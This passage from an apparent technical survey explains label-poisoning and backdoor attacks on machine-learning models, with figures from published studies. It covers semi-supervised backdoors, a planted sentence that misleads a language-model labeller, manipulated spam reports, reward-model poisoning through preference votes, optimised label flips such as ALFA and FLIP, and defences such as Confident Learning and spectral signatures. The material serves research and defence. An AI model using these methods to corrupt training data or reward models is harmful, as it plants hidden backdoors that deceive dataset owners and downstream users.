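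- An attacker who adds a trigger to images of other classes can't force the model to give them the target label. The poisoned images must therefore really belong to the target class.
- The distortions often cover or crop out a small trigger, so the trigger has to fill the whole image.
- Finely calculated patterns stop working when the distortions add noise, so the trigger has to be simple and repetitive.

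Shejwalkar and colleagues settled on a faint grid of bright pixels. To make "horse" the target class, the attacker adds the grid to some pictures of horses and puts them online. Early in training, the model learns what a horse looks like from the clean labelled images, and correctly gives the poisoned pictures the pseudo-label "horse". It then trains on them with that label, and comes to rely on the grid because the grid is the same in every poisoned picture and much simpler than a horse. This explanation matched measurements during training, which showed that the attack success rate began to rise only after the model had started to label the poisoned pictures as horses.

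The attacker poisoned 0.2% of the training data in nearly all the tests, which came to 100 images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, about 150 for the house numbers in SVHN, and 200 for STL-10. The exception was UDA on CIFAR-10, where the attacker used 0.1%. These are the attack success rates, in percent, for five training methods:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
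| MixMatch | 96.8 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 92.8 |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3 | 51.1 | 82.2 | 97.1 |
| UDA | 81.5 | 95.5 | 57.1 | Not tested |
| FixMatch | 88.1 | 97.1 | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| FlexMatch | 87.9 | 50.1 | 49.8 | Not tested |

The rate exceeded 80% in 14 of the 18 cases and was between about 50% and 57% in the other four. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points and sometimes rose slightly.

A poisoning budget of 0.2% is large next to the labelled data. For FixMatch on CIFAR-10, the owner labelled only 100 images, ten in each class, so the attacker's 100 horse images outnumbered the owner's labelled horses by ten to one. Checking the labelled images carefully would not have revealed the attack, because all of them were clean.

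The attack's success rate was above 60% when the attacker poisoned 0.2% to 0.4% of the data. It fell when the attacker poisoned more, because the model then gave some of the poisoned images other labels and so linked the grid to several classes. The attack also tended to be weaker against classes that the model classified poorly. When only 65% to 72% of a class's clean test images got the right label, fewer of the poisoned images got the pseudo-label that the attacker needed. Improving a semi-supervised model can therefore make this attack more effective.

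Shejwalkar and colleagues also tried several defences. On CIFAR-10 with FixMatch, further training on clean data reduced the attack's success rate from 88% to 82%, and Fine-Pruning reduced it to 83%. NAD was the most effective, reducing it to 64%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by about five points. The owner could also have people check a sample of the unlabelled images, but this would reduce the saving that makes the method attractive, and they might miss the grid, which changed pixel values by only 20 out of 255.

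### Language models as annotators

A language model can label training data for another model. The dataset owner writes a prompt that defines the labels, adds an item to it, and stores the language model's answer as the item's label. The other model, usually smaller and cheaper to run, then trains on the labeled items.

When a language model assigns labels, the writer of an item can try to manipulate the answer, as with features that a language model computes. Suppose 300 scams contain the sentence "This is a verified notice from your bank's billing service", and the language model labels them all legitimate. A smaller filter trained on those labels can learn to associate those words with legitimate mail, even if it can't process the meaning of sentences. The sentence that manipulated the language model then works as a backdoor in the filter, like the footer in the three-rule example.

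The usual quality check would probably miss this. Suppose the owner has a language model label 100,000 messages, then has people label a random 200 of them. If the people and the model agree on 180, the estimated accuracy is 90%, give or take about four percentage points. The 300 mislabeled scams make up 0.3% of the messages, so the sample has a 55% chance of containing none of them. If it contains one, the owner sees one more mistake among about twenty.

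Taking a majority vote over repeated labels from the same model helps only with random variation, because the model reads the same misleading sentence each time. A more direct test is to delete one sentence at a time and label the message again. If the label changes when a sentence about verification is deleted, a person should review the message. The test requires many more calls to the model, so an owner might run it only on messages that share a sentence with many other messages.

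The prompt and model affect the labels even without an attacker. A prompt that defines spam as "unwanted mail" and one that defines it as "fraudulent mail" will produce different labels for an honest but annoying newsletter. Items whose labels change when the owner rewords the prompt are also likely to be the easiest for an attacker to get mislabeled. If the supplier updates the model partway through labeling, the dataset may mix two slightly different definitions of the same label, much as VirusTotal's labels change when its engines do. Recording the prompt and model version with each label at least lets the owner find and redo the affected labels.

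### Spam reports

A crowdsourcing platform can assign items to workers at random, but the sender of an email decides who receives it, and therefore who can report it. Spammers can send messages to accounts they control and click "not spam" themselves, supplying both the input and the label. The campaigns against Gmail around 2016, which the NIST taxonomy describes, show that spammers do try to influence what a filter learns.

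Spammers may be able to corrupt labels without clicking anything, because not reporting a message can also affect its label. Suppose a provider labels a mailing as spam if more than 1% of its recipients report it. A scam goes to 5,000 people and 100 of them report it, which is 2%. If the spammer also sends it to 6,000 accounts of their own and doesn't report it from any of them, the rate falls to 100 / 11,000 = 0.9%, and all 11,000 copies get the label "legitimate".

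Pushing the scam below the limit took thousands of accounts, but an attacker can push a competitor's newsletter above it with far fewer. If 20 of the newsletter's 5,000 subscribers report it, the rate is 0.4%. An attacker who subscribes with 31 accounts and reports it from all of them raises the rate to 51 / 5,031, just over 1%.

A provider can make both attacks harder by counting reports only from accounts with a long record of ordinary use, and by ignoring reports from groups of accounts that always receive the same mail. A reputation score based on past reports is less reliable, because an attacker can earn a good score by reporting obvious spam correctly, as disguised crowd workers do.

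### Preference votes

Developers of chatbots use a related kind of label. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A reward model learns from these votes to give each answer a score, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. A common formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

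where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. A label flip in this setting means swapping the preferred answer and the rejected one.

As with spam filters, rare properties are the easiest to corrupt. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, and in 40 of them exactly one answer recommends a certain travel agency. If that answer wins 20 times and loses 20 times, the recommendation has no effect on the score. An attacker then adds 60 comparisons in which it wins, equal to 0.6% of the original dataset. Answers with the recommendation have now won 80 times and lost 20 times. A reward model that uses only this property would raise their score by ln(80 / 20) ≈ 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% chance of beating an answer without the recommendation.

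The same 60 votes would hardly change the result for a common property. If the longer answer wins 3,000 of 5,000 comparisons, adding 60 that the shorter answer wins lowers the longer answer's share of wins from 60% to 59.3%.

An attacker who can write some of the answers doesn't need to vote dishonestly, either. They can make the answers that recommend the agency better in every other way, and honest voters will choose them. The reward model may then learn to favour the agency even though every vote in the dataset is sincere.

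A corrupted reward model doesn't automatically corrupt the chatbot. The chatbot learns from scores on the answers it produces during training, so if it never recommends the agency, it never receives the extra reward. An attack large enough to change the reward model may therefore be too small to change the chatbot, and an experiment that measures only the reward model can overstate the attack's effect.

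## What an attacker achieves by changing labels alone

Colluding crowd workers, false spam reports and misled labelling rules put wrong labels on inputs but leave the inputs unchanged. An attacker who can change only labels can still lower a model's accuracy. They can also plant a backdoor, even though the trigger never appears in the training data.

### Which labels to flip

Suppose a training set has n examples with labels of +1 or −1, and the attacker can flip at most m of them. Let zᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips label i and 0 otherwise, so that the victim receives the label yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ). The attacker looks for the flips that maximise

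Σ ℓ(w, x, y), summed over a clean validation set,

where w is the set of weights that minimises

Σᵢ ℓ(w, xᵢ, yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ)), summed over the training set, with Σ zᵢ ≤ m.

Here ℓ is the loss, and the validation set represents the inputs that the model will receive later. The problem has two levels because the attacker's sum depends on weights that the victim computes afterwards. The attack on LASSO had the same structure, but there the attacker could change a poisoned file slightly and check whether the damage grew, whereas a label can only be flipped or left as it is.

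A nearest-mean classifier shows why the choice of label matters. It averages the training points in each class and assigns a new point to the class with the closer average. If class A has points at 1, 2 and 3 and class B has points at 7, 8 and 9, the means are 2 and 8, and the boundary is halfway between them at 5. An attacker who wants more B points to be classified as A relabels some of B's training points as A.

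| Points relabelled as A | Mean of A | Mean of B | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 9 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 5.625 |
| 7 | 3.25 | 8.5 | 5.875 |
| 8 and 9 | 4.6 | 7 | 5.8 |
| 7 and 8 | 4.2 | 9 | 6.6 |

Flipping the point at 9 does less harm than flipping the point at 7, even though it moves A's mean further to the right. B loses its rightmost point, so B's mean moves left and cancels part of the shift. Flipping the point at 7 moves both means right. If the validation set contains a B point at 5.85, flipping 7 makes the model misclassify it, while flipping both 8 and 9 does not.

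Flips in opposite directions can cancel completely. If the attacker relabels 7 as A and 3 as B, the means become 3.33 and 6.67 and the boundary returns to 5. Random flips tend to go in both directions, which is one reason they usually do less damage than flips an attacker chooses.

### Random and chosen flips on simple models

An attacker can try every combination of label flips on six points, but larger datasets have far too many combinations. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried to search exhaustively for the best 20 flips among 300 examples. There were more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and they stopped the program after a month.

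A support vector machine (SVM) minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. Its basic form draws a straight boundary, but it can draw curved ones by using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The RBF kernel is a common choice. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, had already made a preliminary study of how well SVMs withstand label flips, using a rule of thumb to choose which labels to flip.

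Xiao, Xiao and Eckert replaced the two-level problem with an easier one. Their method, ALFA, looks for labels that the original model fits very badly but the retrained model will fit very well. If S is the clean training set, S′ is the same set after the flips, and f_S and f_S′ are the models trained on each, ALFA minimises

g(S′, f_S′) − g(S′, f_S),

where g combines a model's hinge loss on S′ with the penalty on its weights. When the first term is low, the victim's training will accept the new labels. When the second is high, those labels contradict what the clean model had learned. ALFA alternates between training an SVM on the current labels and choosing new labels for the current SVM, and it allows fractional flips until the end. For 300 examples this took about three seconds.

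The paper compares ALFA with three simpler strategies. One flips labels at random. "Nearest first" flips the points closest to the boundary, as a careless annotator might, and "furthest first" flips the points furthest from it, which are the most obvious cases. The table shows the test error, in percent, on two artificial datasets after each strategy had flipped 20 of 100 training labels.

| True boundary | SVM | No flips | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | ALFA |
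|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Linear | 1.8 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 21.8 |
| Straight | RBF | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 26.5 | 32.4 |
| Parabolic | Linear | 23.5 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 40.5 | 48.0 |
| Parabolic | RBF | 5.1 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 40.8 |

Random flips left the error almost unchanged on the straight boundary, but they nearly doubled the error of the RBF version on the parabolic one, even though the paper describes the error under random flips as almost unchanged. ALFA did much more damage than random flips in all four cases, while nearest first differed little from random flips in three of them.

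Against the SVM, flipping the labels of points furthest from the boundary first worked better than flipping the nearest first, the opposite of the result for the nearest-mean classifier. SVMs tolerate a few errors close to the boundary, where a wrong label produces a hinge loss of about 1. A point with a score of 3 produces a loss of 4 when its label is wrong, so training can reduce the loss more by moving the boundary to fit it. An attacker therefore can't rely on one rule for all learners. ALFA did better than both rules because it accounts for the victim's retraining.

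On ten real datasets, each with 200 training examples, ALFA often needed only 20 flips to raise the RBF version's error to 50%, which is no better than guessing on these balanced test sets. Furthest first sometimes raised the error above 50%, which is less useful to an attacker because the owner could recover some accuracy by reversing every prediction.

The linear SVM needed more flipped labels than the RBF SVM to reach 50% error. As the training set grew, the share of labels that had to be flipped stayed roughly the same for the linear SVM and increased for the RBF SVM. An attacker who wants to ruin a linear model's overall accuracy therefore needs more flips for a larger dataset, as with the dictionary attack on spam filters.

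Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) used a more direct method in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*. Their attacker flips one label, retrains the model, records the validation loss, and restores the label. After testing every label, the attacker keeps the flip that raises the loss most and repeats the search on the remaining labels. With 100 training examples and 20 flips, this takes 100 + 99 + … + 81 = 1,810 training runs. The method can miss the best combination of flips because the attacker never undoes a flip that has been kept.

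They tested it on a linear classifier with 100 training examples from each of three datasets. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the average test error by 2.8 on breast cancer diagnosis, by 4.5 on spam and by 6.0 on telling a handwritten 1 from a 7. Suya and colleagues found the same digit task hard to poison, but they allowed a budget of only 3%. A sixfold increase can also leave a modest error if the clean model makes very few mistakes.

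These experiments favor the attacker. The training sets are tiny, and the attacker can change many of the labels and knows all the training data and the learning algorithm. Paudice and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic for practical attacks but use them to estimate the worst case.

### Wrong labels in deep networks

A linear model with few weights can't fit wrong labels scattered among many correct ones. A deep network often can, because it has enough weights to memorise individual examples. Zhao and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues' finding that deep networks overfit wrong labels and have no built-in way to tell them from correct ones. They add that the owner may discover the problem only from abnormal test errors, after paying for the whole training run.

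How far the damage spreads depends on which examples are mislabelled. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, relabelled randomly chosen CIFAR-10 trucks as another class and trained ResNet-32, a small image network. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 92.4% with no labels changed, 87.6% with 2,500 trucks relabelled (half of those in the training set), and 83.0% with all 5,000 relabelled. Trucks make up a tenth of the test set, so the network mostly lost the ability to recognise trucks and remained about as accurate on the other nine classes.

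By contrast, flipping a chosen 10% of the labels reduced many of the RBF models to chance accuracy. Those flips were optimised for general damage and the SVMs had only 200 training examples, so the comparison doesn't show that deep networks resist label flips better.

Some newer models, called tabular foundation models, don't need a training run on the owner's data because they receive labelled rows as part of their input for each prediction. The simplest attack in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is label flipping, which relabels some malicious rows as benign. An attacker with a copy of such a model could presumably test a set of flips by running it, without the repeated retraining that makes the search for effective flips slow on other models.

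### Altered numbers in regression

In regression the labels are numbers, so an attacker can choose how wrong to make them. If the victim fits a straight line by least squares, raising the label of point i by Δ changes the slope by

Δ × (xᵢ − x̄) / Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the mean of the inputs. Suppose five points at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have labels equal to x, so that the fitted line is y = x. The sum in the denominator is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. If the attacker raises the last label from 5 to 15, the slope increases by 10 × 2 / 10 = 2, and the line becomes y = 3x − 4. The prediction at x = 5 rises from 5 to 11, and the prediction at x = 1 falls from 1 to −1. Raising the middle label by 10 instead leaves the slope alone and raises every prediction by 2.

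Doubling Δ doubles the effect, so an attacker can do unlimited damage by changing a single label unless the owner restricts labels to a plausible range. For least squares, the attacker can also use the formula to calculate the effect of any change to the labels in advance, without repeatedly retraining the model.

### A backdoor without a tampered image

Jha and colleagues showed that flipped labels can also plant a backdoor for a trigger that appears in none of the training images. Their attack, FLIP (Flipping Labels to Inject Poison), chooses labels so that training on ordinary photos changes the network's weights in much the same way as training on photos with the trigger would.

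A linear model illustrates why this is possible, because each training step adds multiples of the input features to the weights. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the trigger darkens the first and brightens the second by the same amount, (−1, +1). One clean image is (5, 7) and another is (7, 5). If the labels make training push the first image towards "deer" and the second away from it equally strongly, the weights for "deer" change by a multiple of (5, 7) − (7, 5) = (−2, +2). This is twice the trigger's pattern, although neither image contains the trigger. A deep network is more complicated, but with 50,000 images an attacker has a great many combinations to choose from.

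In the main experiments the attacker wants trucks with the trigger to come out as deer. FLIP has three steps:

1. The attacker adds triggered trucks labelled "deer" to their own copy of the dataset and trains a network on it. This network, the expert, has an ordinary backdoor. The attacker saves its weights at many points during training.
2. The attacker searches for soft labels for the clean images. A soft label spreads its weight over several classes, such as 70% truck and 30% deer. The aim is for training on clean images with these labels to reproduce the expert's training steps.
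3. The attacker turns the strongest of the soft labels into ordinary flips and leaves the other labels correct.

For the second step, the attacker picks a saved set of weights θₖ and takes two separate training steps from it. One uses the expert's batch, including the triggered images, and leads to θₖ₊₁. The other uses the same batch with clean versions of those images and the current soft labels, and leads to φₖ₊₁. The matching loss is

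‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖².

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the expert's step goes from (0, 0) to (3, 4). If a step on clean images with the current labels leads to (3, 0), the loss is 4² / (3² + 4²) = 16 / 25 = 0.64. The attacker then adjusts the soft labels to reduce the loss. If the step now leads to (3, 3), the loss falls to 1 / 25 = 0.04. The denominator stops the large steps at the start of training from dominating the search.

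Matching single steps avoids the hardest part of the two-level problem, because the attacker never has to work out how a label affects an entire training run. If the loss were zero at every step, training on the clean images would reproduce the expert exactly. In practice the trained model diverges from the expert, and Jha and colleagues rely on the divergence staying small when the loss is small.

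The third step ranks the images by how strongly their soft labels favour a wrong class. The search stores each soft label as raw scores, one per class. If a photo of a truck ends up with 3.0 for "deer" and 2.1 for "truck", its margin is the difference, 0.9. The attacker flips the m labels with the largest margins, each to its highest-scoring wrong class.

### How well FLIP works

Jha and colleagues tested three triggers: a faint wave pattern across the image, a small black-and-white patch in each corner, and three altered pixels. The table gives results for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, in percent. Its last column shows the attack success rate when the attacker relabels randomly chosen trucks instead.

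| Labels flipped | Clean accuracy (wave) | FLIP, wave | FLIP, patches | FLIP, three pixels | Random trucks, wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 91.7 | 87.2 | 99.6 | 10.8 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 21.2 | 16.2 |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |

With 1,000 flipped labels and the wave trigger, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a clean model. Accuracy on clean inputs fell from 92.4% to 90.7%, which is the relative drop of 1.8% given in the abstract. With the corner patches, 300 flips were enough for a 95% success rate. A trigger of three altered pixels was too weak for this method.

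Jha and colleagues also tried the obvious shortcut of flipping the labels of the trucks that looked most like the wave pattern, but 1,000 flips achieved 17.9%, hardly better than random selection. With 5,000 flips, both approaches reached about 95%, but every truck in the training set then had the wrong label. The network would have misclassified most trucks with or without the trigger, so the 95% isn't evidence of a backdoor.

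The 1.7-point drop in clean accuracy is probably easier to notice than it sounds, because the extra mistakes may be concentrated in one class. FLIP puts most of its flips on the class it attacks. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a reproduction of the attack, found that 1,297 of 1,500 flips were on trucks. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a 1.7-point drop is 170 extra mistakes. If nearly all of them were among the 1,000 trucks, accuracy on trucks would fall by up to 17 points, and an owner who checked each class separately would see it.

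The results were weaker on other networks and datasets. With 1,000 flips and the wave trigger, FLIP succeeded 81% of the time on ResNet-18, a larger network, and 48% on VGG-19. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the success rate never rose above 57%. Attacking images of any class instead of only trucks also lowered the success rate on ResNet-32, from 99.4% to 88.9%.

### What the attacker has to know

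In these tests the attacker knew the victim's network and training data. Jha and colleagues relaxed both assumptions. An attack using 1,500 label flips designed on ResNet-32 worked 98.0% of the time on ResNet-18, compared with 82.4% when the flips were designed on ResNet-18 itself. Changing the training algorithm as well didn't stop the attack. The paper describes the loss of clean accuracy in the ResNet-18 test as almost nothing, but it reports a fall from 94.1% to 91.8%.

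The attack transferred less well to a very different setup, in which the victim trained only the last layer of a large pretrained vision transformer. There, 1,500 label flips designed on ResNet-32 succeeded 40% of the time.

Missing data hurt the attack more. The victim still trained on all 50,000 images, but the attacker could see and relabel only some of them:

| Share of the data the attacker has | Attack success with 1,000 flips | With 1,500 flips |
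|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.7% | 21.8% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| 60% | 85.5% | 92.4% |
| 80% | 96.6% | 98.5% |
| 100% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

Jha and colleagues conclude that the best label flips depend more on the images and the trigger than on the details of training. They estimate that an attacker needs just under an hour on one graphics processor to train a single expert and find the labels. Flips found with one expert still succeeded 98.0% of the time.

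The harder part is getting the flips into the dataset. FLIP needs particular wrong labels on particular images, and those labels must still be there after any voting. That is hard to achieve through crowdsourcing, which Jha and colleagues present as one of the main dangers. With five randomly assigned workers per image, an attacker with 20% of the accounts would control the vote on only about 2,900 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, far fewer than the 10,000 the attacker had in the weakest row of the table. A company that labels the whole dataset, or an insider who can edit the final labels, could carry out the attack much more easily.

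### Soft labels and distillation

Another model can also supply every label. In knowledge distillation, the owner runs a set of images through a large model, the teacher, and trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for each class. These probabilities are called soft labels.

Researchers had considered distillation a defence against backdoors. If the owner's images are clean, none contains the trigger, so the teacher's labels for them carry little trace of the backdoor. Jha and colleagues confirmed this for an ordinary backdoor. Their teacher assigned the attacker's chosen label to 99.9% of triggered images, but the student did so for only 0.2% and classified clean images with 94.4% accuracy.

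Their second attack, softFLIP, gets around this by skipping FLIP's rounding step. The attacker hands over the soft labels themselves, mixed with the correct labels in a proportion α. Setting α = 0 uses the attacker's labels unchanged, and α = 1 would give the correct ones. These are the results for ResNet-18 with the wave trigger:

| α | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.0% | 98.7% |
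| 0.4 | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| 0.8 | 93.7% | 86.1% |
| 0.9 | 93.9% | 33.6% |

A model trained on correct labels had a clean accuracy of 94.1%. At α = 0.8, softFLIP, which changes many labels slightly, lowered this by 0.4 points and succeeded 86% of the time. FLIP, which changed 1,000 labels completely, lowered the same network's clean accuracy by 1.4 points and succeeded 81% of the time.

In this experiment the attacker gave the student a finished list of labels. A dishonest labelling service could do the same if it had seen the images in advance. Someone who publishes a teacher for others to download would have a harder task, because the teacher would have to produce the soft labels the attack needs for images the attacker may never have seen. Still, the result shows that a student trained on clean images can be corrupted through its labels.

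### Objects as triggers

FLIP's attacker starts with a trigger and has to find photos that can teach it to a model. An attacker can instead choose a trigger that the photos already contain. *Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) does this for multi-label models, which list all the objects in a picture. Its trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, such as a person, a car and a traffic light.

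To make a model miss traffic lights, the attacker finds every training image that contains a person, a car and a traffic light, and deletes "traffic light" from its labels. The trained model should then overlook the traffic light whenever a person and a car are also present. The attacker can also add a label for an object that isn't there, such as a truck, or replace one object's label with another.

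To select the combination, Chen and colleagues first discard long ones, which are harder for a model to learn because many images contain only some of the objects and still have correct labels. Those labels teach the model to keep reporting the traffic light. They also discard combinations that are too rare to teach or so common that the owner might notice. The attacker then picks the remaining combination that would do the most harm. To make an object disappear from the model's output, the attacker chooses the object least closely associated with the trigger.

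The disappearance attack altered the labels of 1.5% of the images in Microsoft COCO and 5% of those in two versions of Pascal VOC, another collection of everyday photos. Across two types of model, it succeeded on between 85% and 96% of the images that a clean model had labelled correctly. Average precision, the usual measure of quality for this task, fell by at most 1.5 points. The 98% success rate in the paper's abstract is the highest reached at any point during training. In the same test, the attack succeeded 96.1% of the time on the model with the best clean performance, which is the one an owner would have kept.

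The attacker doesn't need to edit any image when the model is in use, either. But ordinary street scenes also set off the backdoor, because about one COCO image in 70 contains the trigger combination of a person, a car and a traffic light. An owner who tested the model on busy crossings would notice that it misses traffic lights. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supports this with later measurements. On one of the VOC datasets, the method of Chen and colleagues left average precision at 91.8% overall but only 74.8% for the attacked class.

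### Triggers found by a generator

Single-label attacks have the same problem. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), by Rong and colleagues, describes an attack where the attacker relabels a chosen group of images as the target class, and later alters other images slightly to resemble that group. Some clean images may already resemble it closely enough to trigger the backdoor. Xu and colleagues argue that this explains the loss of accuracy in all such attacks. If the attacker mislabels the 5% of training images that share a feature, about 5% of clean test images will have it too, and the model will tend to misclassify them.

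Their solution is to find a feature so distinctive that a network can learn it from very few examples. The method, called GCB, trains a generator that makes two versions of each image. Three requirements shape the difference between them:

- A second network tries to tell generated images from real ones, which forces the generator to use a feature that occurs in real photos.
- A third network, the recogniser, has to tell the two versions apart, which makes the feature easy to detect.
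- All the networks receive the image's true class, which encourages a feature unrelated to that class. It might be the colour of the background.

The recogniser then scores the real training images, and the attacker relabels those in which the feature is strongest. Once the victim's model is in use, the attacker runs a new image through the generator to add the feature.

On CIFAR-10, GCB had a 98.5% success rate after flipping the labels of 50 images, or 0.1% of the dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, flipping the same share gave a success rate of only 45.9%, but flipping 0.5% raised it to 92.1%. Across six datasets, Xu and colleagues report that flipping 0.5% of the labels gave an average success rate of 92.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. The comparison attack flipped 10% of the labels for a 50.9% success rate and lowered clean accuracy by 8.6 points.

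GCB also did much better than FLIP when the attacker could see only a tenth of the training set, succeeding 90.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 compared with 20.4% for FLIP. This makes the attack more plausible for an individual annotator, though voting among annotators would still hinder it.

The comparison is not entirely fair to FLIP, because GCB selects its own trigger while FLIP uses a trigger given in advance. An attacker who wants a particular sticker to fool a camera can't use GCB. Xu and colleagues also say that FLIP depends heavily on knowing the victim's network, whereas Jha and colleagues found that it transferred well between two ResNets. They may disagree partly because Xu and colleagues attacked images of every class, while Jha and colleagues ran their transfer tests only on trucks.

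GCB can plant a backdoor in a regression model too. Xu and colleagues altered 1% of the numerical labels in a task they call ColorCIFAR10. The mean squared distance between the model's predictions for triggered images and the attacker's chosen value fell from 0.296 to 0.029. The error on clean images rose only from 0.0128 to 0.0141, so a check of overall accuracy would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

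Training methods designed for noisy labels gave little protection. Xu and colleagues tried five of them, including DivideMix, which treats examples with suspicious labels as unlabelled. GCB still succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 and between 78% and 94% of the time on CIFAR-100. These methods assume that wrong labels follow no pattern, but GCB mislabels images that share an obvious feature, and a network learns that pattern as readily as a true one. Similarly, in the 2012 SVM experiments, ALFA still did great damage to a version of the SVM built to withstand random label noise.

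## Finding and removing corrupted examples before training

A label audit tries to find wrong labels before training. It scores every example by how suspect its label looks, and the dataset's owner then deletes or relabels the most suspect examples. Training methods built for noisy labels instead leave the wrong labels in the dataset and try to limit their effect.

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Arnab Dey and Mohammad Mahfuzul Islam divide an audit into three choices: the feature space in which to compare examples, the score to compute in that space, and the rule for deciding which examples to delete based on their scores. For a small table, the owner can often compare the raw features. Goldblum and colleagues note that such comparisons may mean little for images or text, so audits of photos usually compare embeddings from a neural network.

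### Neighbours and class means

The simplest score compares an example's label with the labels of the k examples nearest to it:

d = (number of the k nearest neighbours with a different label) / k.

Suppose a photo of a truck is labelled "deer", and k = 20. If 17 of its nearest neighbours are labelled "truck", one "car" and two "deer", its score is 18 / 20 = 0.9. With the correct label, the same photo would score 3 / 20 = 0.15. Deleting every example that scores above 0.5 removes those whose labels differ from the labels of most of their neighbours.

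Paudice and colleagues use neighbours to correct examples' labels instead of deleting the examples. They give an example the most common label among its k nearest neighbours if at least a fraction η of those neighbours have that label. The most harmful label flips tend to be far from the decision boundary, where they stand out because they are surrounded by correctly labelled examples of their true class.

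In tests with 20% of the labels flipped, relabelling with η = 0.5 brought the error back to about what it was with clean labels on the breast cancer and spam data, and slightly above that on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels. The owner needed 100 trusted examples to choose k, as many as were in the training set.

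Another score uses the average embedding of each class, which Dey and Islam call a prototype:

p = (similarity to the closest class mean) − (similarity to the mean of the assigned class).

If the truck has a similarity of 0.8 to the truck mean and 0.3 to the deer mean, it scores 0.5 when labelled "deer" and 0 when labelled "truck". This score ranks the worst examples more finely than counting neighbours does, because the neighbour score can take only 21 values when k = 20. In one of Dey and Islam's tests, 396 images tied for the highest neighbour score.

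The class means depend on labels that may be corrupted, so trucks relabelled as deer pull the deer mean towards trucks. Dey and Islam reduce this effect by dropping the 20% of each class furthest from its mean and recalculating the mean. The "prototype audit" below uses these trimmed means.

### Training loss and Confident Learning

An owner who has already trained a model on the data can look for wrong labels by checking the model's loss on each example. If the model gives the assigned label a probability of 0.9, the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.1. At a probability of 0.02, it is 3.9. But a deep network can memorise wrong labels, which lowers the loss on those examples too.

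Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, avoid this by using predictions from models that did not train on the example. The owner splits the data into parts, trains on all but one, predicts the labels of the part left out, and repeats this for every part. The method then works as follows:

1. For each class j, it calculates a threshold t_j, the average probability that the models give to class j for examples labelled j.
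2. It looks for examples with some other label whose probability for class j is at least t_j. If several classes pass, it takes the most probable.
3. It counts these examples for each pair of assigned and suspected labels, and uses the counts to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong.
4. It removes the suspect examples. The remaining ones get weights that compensate for what each class has lost.

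Suppose the model gives messages labelled "spam" an average spam probability of 0.9, and messages labelled "legitimate" an average legitimate probability of 0.7. These averages are the thresholds. If a message labelled "spam" has a 0.75 probability of being legitimate, the method flags it as possibly mislabelled, because 0.75 exceeds 0.7. If a message labelled "legitimate" has a 0.75 probability of being spam, the method doesn't flag it, because 0.75 is below 0.9. Separate thresholds keep the method from flagging too many messages just because the model is overconfident about one class.

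Northcutt and colleagues prove that their method, Confident Learning, finds every label error under certain conditions. On ImageNet, it estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile". The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, so that every leopard is equally likely to be labelled "jaguar". This reasonably describes many honest mistakes, but an attacker who picks particular images has no reason to follow it. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors Confident Learning flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognised.

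### Looking for a hidden group

Some audits search each class for a small, unusual group of examples, without checking whether each label fits its input. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced one for backdoors in which the attacker adds a trigger to images and gives them the target label. The target class then contains both real members and triggered images. Because the trigger predicts the label so well, training tends to make it a prominent feature, which separates the two groups.

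The owner first trains a network on the suspect data. For each class, the method takes the embeddings of all its examples and finds v, the direction in which they vary most. This is the first principal component, and an example's score is

τ = ((embedding − class mean) · v)².

If the owner thinks at most 500 examples are poisoned, the method deletes 1.5 times that number from each class, removing the 750 examples with the highest scores. The owner then trains a new network on the remaining examples.

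Tran and colleagues prove that this direction separates the two groups if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of each group in any direction. The proof requires the means to be about 11σ apart with 5% poison and about 24σ apart with 1%. They did not try to find the smallest constant that works, but the formula shows why a small amount of poison is harder to find this way.

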